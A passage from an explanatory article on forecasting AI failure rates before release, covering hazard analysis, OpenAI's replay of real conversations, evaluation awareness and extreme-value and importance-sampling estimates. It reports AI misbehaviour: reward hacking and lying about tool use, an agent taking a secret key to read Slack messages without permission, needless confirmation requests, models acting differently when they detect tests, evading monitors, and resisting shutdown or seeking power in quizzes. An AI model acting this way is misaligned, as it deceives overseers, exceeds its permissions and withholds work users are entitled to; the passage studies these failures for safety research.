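Huang and colleagues then checked the score against behaviour in simulations. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as killing another program to free memory or tricking a second agent into handing over its access rights, and made 20 versions of each, for 400 cases in all. A case counted as a failure if the model took the harmful action and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not catch it. Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual pairs of model and scenario, it was 0.57.

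These results are promising, but the first is imprecise. It comes from 13 models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. A correlation of 0.57 means the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates. This can help developers decide what to examine first, but it is not enough to clear a model for a particular use.

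A more serious problem is that the score and the scenarios are based on the same list of 13 motives, capabilities and forms of evasion. The team built every scenario by combining one of each, so the study could not show whether the list leaves anything out. Some prompts also pushed hard towards the failure, including one that instructed the agent to keep a hidden copy of malicious code. A model that complies may just be following instructions, which is worth knowing but differs from trying to escape control on its own.

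The most useful result may be the diagnosis of a model's specific weaknesses. Huang and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, only on the motives where it had scored badly, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was good at, the rate fell to 22%. The models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but these scores are not probabilities of losing control. The score is also little help with the invented coding agent, which deletes photographs by mistake, without any motive.

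### Can a list of hazards be complete?

The main objection to all these methods is that they cannot show that a list of hazards is complete. Ziosi and colleagues include among their open questions how to identify events that have no precedent and how to account for unknown risks that existing techniques capture poorly. They also repeat a warning that ready-made catalogues of AI risks help reduce blind spots but can give a misleading sense of completeness.

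*Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes between knowing the possible events but not how likely they are, and being unable to conceive of all the possible events. It calls the second "radical uncertainty" and places frontier AI in that category. More data would help estimate the probability of a known event, but it is hard to know what data to collect about an event nobody has imagined.

People also disagree about what belongs on the list. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, it is unclear which hazardous events frontier developers ought to identify. For example, giving a system the wrong goal might always be a hazard, or it might be one only when the system is superintelligent and scheming.

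Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim is reasonable, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command that it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But this proves only that the four categories are enough. An analyst still has to decide what goes into the diagram and then fill in the table. Suppose the customer runs a program that keeps a second copy of every file online and removes that copy whenever the original disappears. If the diagram omits this program, the analyst may count the online copy as a backup, and filling in the table carefully won't correct the mistake. Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts would probably produce different diagrams and identify different hazards from the same sources.

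Mylius makes the more modest and more defensible argument that, without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that no significant risk has been missed. This does not imply that a systematic method provides that certainty, but such a method does give reviewers something to check. They can see that a cell is empty or that the snapshot program has no feedback, and ask why, which is much harder to do with a list from a brainstorming session.

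Comparing two separate analyses can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios for the coding agent, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If its 15 scenarios are also about half of the total, there are about 30. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate of five is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

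It would be worse still if both teams relied on the same AI model for ideas. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest and group scenarios, and they warn that this can skew what analysts consider and does not guarantee coverage. They present the results only as candidates. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool. The hazards it finds include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out by email with errors unresolved. Analysing the tool is a sensible precaution, but that analysis can have gaps too.

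The objection therefore stands, but the analysis is still worth doing because developers can prevent the failures they list. They can add to the list by replaying real conversations with a new model and by studying incidents. They can also favour controls that work without knowing the cause of a failure. For example, a company that keeps a snapshot where the agent cannot delete it can restore a customer's photographs whether the agent misread a folder name, obeyed an attacker or did something nobody has thought of.

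## Can replaying real conversations predict how a new model will behave?

Hazard analysis doesn't show how often each failure will happen. Ordinary pre-release evaluations seldom do either, because testers pick prompts that are likely to make a model fail. A model that gives bad answers to 5% of deliberately difficult requests might give them to customers a hundred times less often.

OpenAI has tried to predict how a new model will behave by having it write the next reply in conversations that people have already had with an older model. The company calls this method deployment simulation and describes it in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The full study is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues.

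### The five steps

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. Software removes account details and other identifying information.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new failures to their list and fix the instructions for a grader, a model that labels whether a reply shows a given failure. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
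5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose the grader finds that the candidate model lies about a web search in 20 of 100,000 replayed conversations. If the rate after release is 30 in 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. Few safety tests allow this kind of check. A score on a set of difficult prompts doesn't predict how the model will behave in real use, so its behavior after release can't prove the score wrong.

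### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it has not done.

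The research team made the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, although the model was already in use.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models fail. The other was to assume that each failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

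The simulation did better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The comparison covers 27 cases, made up of nine kinds of harmful content for each of three changes of model. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, against 7 for the difficult prompts. The difference comes from only five cases, in which the simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong. Three of these concern extremism, where no model had failed any difficult prompt, so those prompts could not predict a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

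It was much harder to beat the assumption that nothing would change. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
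| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became more common. For 11 of the 20 types of failure, its prediction was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better, and they report that the data do not support this.

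They point out that the simulation beat an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that assumption is bound to do badly in categories chosen for having changed, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation won only three times.

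Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of failure and release, but much of this probably reflects common failures staying common from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4, the previous release's rates correlated with the observed rates about as well as the forecasts did (0.87 against 0.88, on a logarithmic scale). The typical error is a fairer measure, and OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

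The team found two mistakes in its analysis after it had seen the outcomes. After the corrections, the simulation outperformed the difficult prompts on GPT-5.4 in six of nine categories, down from eight, and the team no longer treats that lead as confirmed. It published both the original and corrected figures.

### Where did the errors come from?

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training in a way its developers did not intend. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It predicted that the problem would nearly disappear, but the problem tripled.

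A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations people had already had with it, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay itself. They then compared this replay with their original one, which used GPT-5.2 conversations, to see how much the change in conversations mattered.

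Differences between the replay and the real service caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay's software generated replies differently from the software that serves customers, and says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging, because engineers can correct their own software more easily than they can predict what customers will do.

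Later results are better but still mixed. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reported median replay errors of 1.2 times for harmful content and 1.5 times for dishonesty and similar failures. Several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI now compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that errors common to both replays largely cancel out. Using this comparison, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, would produce about as much harmful content as GPT-5.5 but 40% more prohibited sexual content, from a low base.

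OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy. The July estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 in 100,000, but the replays showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in measurement. Improving the method is sensible, but a developer who changes it between forecast and outcome can no longer make the check that makes the forecast worth publishing. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future.

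The search for new failures has been tested less than the forecasts have. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over the period. An audit of replayed conversations would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out, but they ran that audit afterwards. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. They conclude that no new failure occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit would detect any new failure that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 conversations.

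### How can a developer replay the work of a coding agent?

A chat is text, so it is easy to replay. To replay the work of the invented coding agent, the company would also need the customer's disk. It can't give an untested agent the real disk, because the agent might delete the photographs. But without a disk, the agent's commands will fail and it will behave differently than it would with a customer.

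OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the computer. When the candidate model issues a command, this tool simulator writes the output that the command would probably have produced. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge model a real run and a simulated run side by side and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the tool simulator a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart.

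Comparing failure rates is a better test of a replay than checking whether it looks real, because a realistic run can still have a different outcome from real use. When GPT-5.4 was replayed on its own tasks, its failure rates were close to those in real use.

OpenAI has since used these replays before releases. They suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit more severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. This is good evidence that the replays can detect a real change. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a near-final version of the same model, so the forecast was not made entirely in advance. OpenAI judged the rates low enough for release and advised customers to supervise the agent on long tasks.

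OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports fewer flagged cases of severe misbehaviour in the replays for the next model. A monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 replayed tasks with Astra, against 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, an employee had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking for permission.

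The fall from 73 to 34 is too large to be chance, but part of it could come from the monitor missing more of Astra's failures. The monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe failures and 40% of Astra's, Astra would appear to fail half as often even if the two models were equally bad. The true gap in detection is probably much smaller, because OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are obvious from the commands alone. Astra also did better than Sol in several tests that counted actions rather than written reasoning.

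### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because a model might behave well only when it notices a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Opus 4.6 that represents being tested, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

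Training can make models more aware that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a model whose test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run.

Most ordinary tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of another copy's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of ordinary tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

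A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified every record from SWE-Bench, a standard set of programming tasks, as a test, but its reasoning during the tasks never mentioned a test of its alignment. It mentioned one in about 27% of cases on tests designed to tempt it into scheming, and in fewer than 0.02% of both real and replayed conversations. Replaying ordinary chats therefore seems to remove most of the clues that the model is being tested, at least for GPT-5.2. OpenAI adds that many of its older tests use real conversations and so avoid the problem, although researchers selected those conversations for being difficult.

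The results for coding agents are less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work. Several different models produced the original work, so OpenAI has good reason to distrust the comparison with 0.76% and considers its side-by-side test more informative. But this does not explain why Astra showed evaluation awareness more than three times as often as Sol. In the side-by-side test, the judge picked the replayed run as the real one 42.6% of the time. That judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may be able to detect more than Sol can.

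OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour by excluding every task on which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so the awareness it mentioned does not account for the improvement. The check cannot rule out an effect from awareness that Astra did not mention in its reasoning.

Outside testers' results were harder to interpret. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets during simulated cybersecurity tasks, and that it often considered whether the environment was simulated. The test overstates the danger if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are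 simulated. But OpenAI notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits in real incidents.

### Can outsiders run the same test?

People outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three of the GPT-5 models. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would show a given failure less often 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

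That is a fairly good result for conversations two or three years old, many of which are very short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that about two-thirds of the conversations in its sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. WildChat prompts still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use, even though the people who wrote them had never used that model.

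Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty grew about threefold, presumably because a grader who can't see a model's doubts can't easily tell that the model is hiding them. A bigger weakness is that WildChat contains little tool use. Errors for the six failures most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outside auditor could therefore learn something from WildChat about a chatbot, but very little about the invented coding agent.

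Public conversations make it possible to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, the WildChat ranking was nearly identical to Petri's (a rank correlation of 0.97). Everyday conversations may therefore reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, though Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking when they repeated the test with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

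OpenAI's researchers produced all of these accuracy figures. Others have published related work, but it does not test the same forecasts. Anthropic ran an automated audit of its Mythos 5.1 model's behaviour and also monitored the model in internal use. Igor Ivanov, an independent researcher, says his method, LURE, produces tests for scheming that models cannot distinguish from real use. Replaying another company's private conversations would be more informative, because it would show whether the method works for models, customers and graders that OpenAI did not choose.

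### What does a replay miss?

Replaying conversations relies on the assumption that customers will use the new model as they used the old one. This is reasonable when one chatbot replaces a similar one, but less so when the new model can do something the old one could not, because few customers will have asked for it. For example, if the invented company's agent becomes the first that can manage a whole disk, the company's old conversations will contain few requests to do that.

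The mix of conversations changes even when a new model has no new ability. Williams and colleagues found that a typical failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. The team now suspects that the most recent conversations make the best sample. Its ChatGPT sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts are less informative about those uses.

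The method tests one reply at a time, in a conversation that the older model helped to write. A new model might have led the conversation in a different direction ten messages earlier, and a replay would not show this. Testing several replies in a row did not noticeably improve the forecasts in experiments that the team describes as preliminary. These experiments offer little assurance about an agent that works for days, where a small mistake can lead to a large one hours later.

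Every forecast also depends on the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it detects. If developers use the same grader before and after release and it misses half of all failures both times, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real cases that people had labelled as severe, and the monitor rated 97.6% of them as severe over repeated trials. It did so for only 69% of 63 borderline cases. When researchers removed a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a failure that nobody had foreseen, it rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, although it still gave 95% of them at least the next rating down.

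Very rare failures may not appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of 120,000 tasks would have only an 11% chance of including one of the invented agent's one-in-a-million deletions. For a 95% chance, the company would have to replay about three million tasks, as many as its customers will run in three days. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more of the conversations in which a failure is more likely, then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

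## How can failures too rare for any test be forecast?

A replay of real conversations can count only the failures that occur in it, and it will probably miss one that happens once in a million tasks. A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not estimate it. To estimate it, a developer has to work from something more common. Researchers have tried measuring how close a model comes to failing on each test question, then estimating how much closer it would come over many more questions. They have also tried deliberately making the failure common, counting how often it occurs, and adjusting the count to estimate the original rate.

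### How close does a query come to failure?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, or p, as the probability that the query produces a given behaviour. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in 3 of 10,000 answers to one query, that query has a p of 0.0003.

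The probability that a model will fail on a query is more informative than a pass or a fail. Suppose two chatbots each refuse all 1,000 queries in a test. The first has a one-in-a-billion chance of answering its riskiest query, and the second has a 1% chance of answering its own. Their test results are identical, but the second chatbot is far more likely to fail after release.

Customers will also send so many queries that some will be riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, forecast the highest p among all those queries, the share of queries whose p is above some threshold, and the probability of at least one failure. All of these depend heavily on the riskiest few queries, so the method extrapolates from the highest values of p in the test.

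### Extending the line

Elicitation probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 1 and often differ by many powers of ten. Jones and colleagues therefore turn each one into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Riskier queries have higher scores. For example, a p of 0.001 gives a score of −1.93. The score can take any value, and a forecast score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

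Let S be the share of queries that score higher than ψ. Among the riskiest queries, the method assumes a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, and each fixed rise in the score cuts the share of queries above it by the same factor. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this shape. Jones and colleagues give some theoretical reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution, but the better argument for it is that it often fits the data.

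They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the riskiest should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The original paper has a minus sign in front of b, apparently by mistake, since the sign does not follow from the previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the version above in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

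Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that p is 0.0001 at the top 1% (the tenth-highest score) and 0.001 at the top 0.1% (the highest). Between these points, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so a tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by 0.75. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75 again.

| Riskiest query in | −log p | Score ψ | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
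| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5% | Forecast |

The riskiest query in 100,000 should therefore produce the failure about 2% of the time, though the developer has never seen that query. (Here a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4. The formula as printed would give 99%.)

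The chance of at least one failure is much higher than 2%, because many other queries add to it. If customers send 100,000 queries and each gets one answer, the riskiest thousand together have about a 40% chance of producing at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a failure.

### Tests on Claude models

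To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries designed to get instructions out of a model. The researchers measured p for these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual highest p.

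In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence containing the harmful information. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, however small it is. But p excludes outputs that give the same information in different words.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure of 86%, which comes from forecasts that used 900 queries to predict results for 90,000. The average miss across all settings was a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that a miss of this size makes no practical difference, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

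Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence. Fitting a line to the top ten scores produced forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When forecasting how many queries would pass a given threshold, the bell curve was off by a factor of several thousand on average, compared with about six for the line.

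A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each query 100 times, or 500 where failures were scarce, and counted the answers that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. When no test query had a p above 50% but a later query did, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time. These forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries.

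The team also tried the method on misaligned actions, using 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the highest p was 0.05, against 0.12 for the bell curve, and the forecast was too low about 24% of the time. But these averages include cases that needed no forecast, because the test had already found a system prompt that made the bad option the more likely one. In the remaining cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a much smaller advantage. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's answers to a quiz may differ from what it does with real tools.

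None of these experiments extrapolated by much more than a factor of a thousand. The team is optimistic in suggesting that a forecast for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, about twice as many as the team checked, and the line has to stay straight throughout. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, but attackers change their queries when they learn what works.

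### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. Part of the error is noise, because the forecasts use only ten scores. With the usual way of plotting the scores, this noise makes the forecast too high on average even when the line is straight, which may help explain why Jones's team forecast too low only a third of the time. Another part comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast will be too high if the scores level off beyond the test, and too low if they climb faster.

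The most serious error occurs when the test contains no example of a rare, risky kind of input. Suppose that one task in 100,000 involves a folder of photographs with a name like "old_project", and that the invented coding agent deletes such a folder one time in ten. This alone would produce the agent's one deletion per million tasks. The company's test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including no such folder. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary tasks, and a line through them might put the chance of deletion on the worst task in a million at 0.1%, when it is actually 10%. A better formula would not help, because the ordinary tasks contain no information about how the agent treats such folders.

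Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts were too low on real prompts. Using 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection, they measured the probability that each of eleven models would begin its reply with an offensive word. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged in size from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the real figure was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

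These numbers make the method look somewhat worse than it usually is, because each forecast used only 44 prompts and the errors reported are those at each model's worst size. Schwarzer and Niekum also used 5,000 prompts to forecast other measures, such as the length of the reply or its toxicity according to an automated rater, and most of those forecasts were too high. They think that some of these measures have a ceiling, which the real scores approach while the forecast line continues past it. For the probability of harmful words, the forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore cannot assume that the forecast errs on the safe side, or correct it with one fixed margin.

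### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model until the forecast is accurate. They randomly split a large set of training tasks into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They use the test set to forecast the riskiest deployment tasks, measure the forecast's error and adjust the model to reduce it. They repeat this with new random splits.

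A model can become more predictable by becoming more harmful. In an early trial, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a harmful reply rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising a task's risk score.

The main experiment was a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks designed to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that the model had not trained with, the method cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast went from being off by a factor of 57 to being off by a factor of 1.8. Ordinary safety training, which taught the model not to reveal passwords, cut the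 squared error by a factor of less than 6.

However, both kinds of training also made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, and an accurate forecast of a probability that small isn't useful. A gentler version of the training, which changes the model as little as possible, is a better test of the idea. It lowered the worst leak probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude and cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4. On the toxic WildChat prompts the factor was 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the training had not used. This is a modest gain, since the forecasts still missed by roughly half as many orders of magnitude as before.

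The approach also worked outside language. It made an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps easier to forecast by a factor of 14, though ordinary training to do the task well did so by a factor of 15. When the researchers added a simple correction to each forecast, the factor rose to 52 with their method and 26 with ordinary training.

This kind of training can go badly wrong. In Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempt on WildChat, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models stopped giving usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks. The penalty meant to keep the models normal applied to the opening of their reasoning instead of the opening of their reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those forecasts as evidence. In the password game, they also checked whether a larger trained model had merely learned to leak the password later in its answer. It had not. The original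 model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers, and the trained model leaked it in none.

Training for predictable failure has two larger limitations. The researchers tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The method also needs training tasks that include the rare, risky ones, and the researchers tested it only on new examples of the types of task the model had trained on. If the company has never thought of photographs in a folder called "old_project", it can't train the agent to be predictable about them.

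### Importance sampling

Forecasting from near-failures is also hard in practice because measuring p can take many runs. The coding agent could delete a folder with many different commands, so the company can't just look up the probability of one fixed sentence. It would have to run each task repeatedly. A thousand runs of each of 1,000 tasks is a million runs. With that many runs, the company could instead try a million different tasks and have a 63% chance of seeing an actual deletion.

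Importance sampling makes p cheaper to measure. The developer makes a version of the model that fails more often, counts its failures, then gives each one less weight to allow for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to harmful answers. If k is the number of answers sampled from the unsafe version, the estimate is:

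p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of the weights of the harmful answers

The weight of an answer is the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each one. Each then has a weight of 0.001, so the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a developer who sampled the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

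To build the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference corresponds roughly to refusing, and removing part of it made the model refuse less. If too much is removed, the unsafe version starts writing answers that the original would almost never give. Most of these answers have a weight near zero, so the estimate depends on the few samples that happen to have larger weights. The researchers therefore blended the two models, or let the unsafe one write only the opening words, and used a search procedure to find the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

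The researchers first showed how much ordinary testing misses. They gave the models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without any tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

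Importance sampling gave much the same estimates as these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Its estimates of lower probabilities are harder to check. One was 5 in a trillion, which a sample of 10,000 answers can't confirm or refute.

The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewrite. A developer who measures p very precisely for one wording may therefore learn little about the others.

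Importance sampling can measure p for each query, and extreme-value forecasting can then extend the results to more queries. Angell's team used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. The test was fairly easy, though, because the team split the rewrites at random. Nearly every request had rewrites in both groups, so the larger group contained hardly anything new.

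Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the AI company Goodfire, also start from an unsafe version of a model but use a second kind of extrapolation instead of importance-sampling weights. They blend the unsafe version with the original in different proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, they could tell which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries, using up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. The method also did better than importance sampling. They tested it on only one small model, and the trend may not hold in others.

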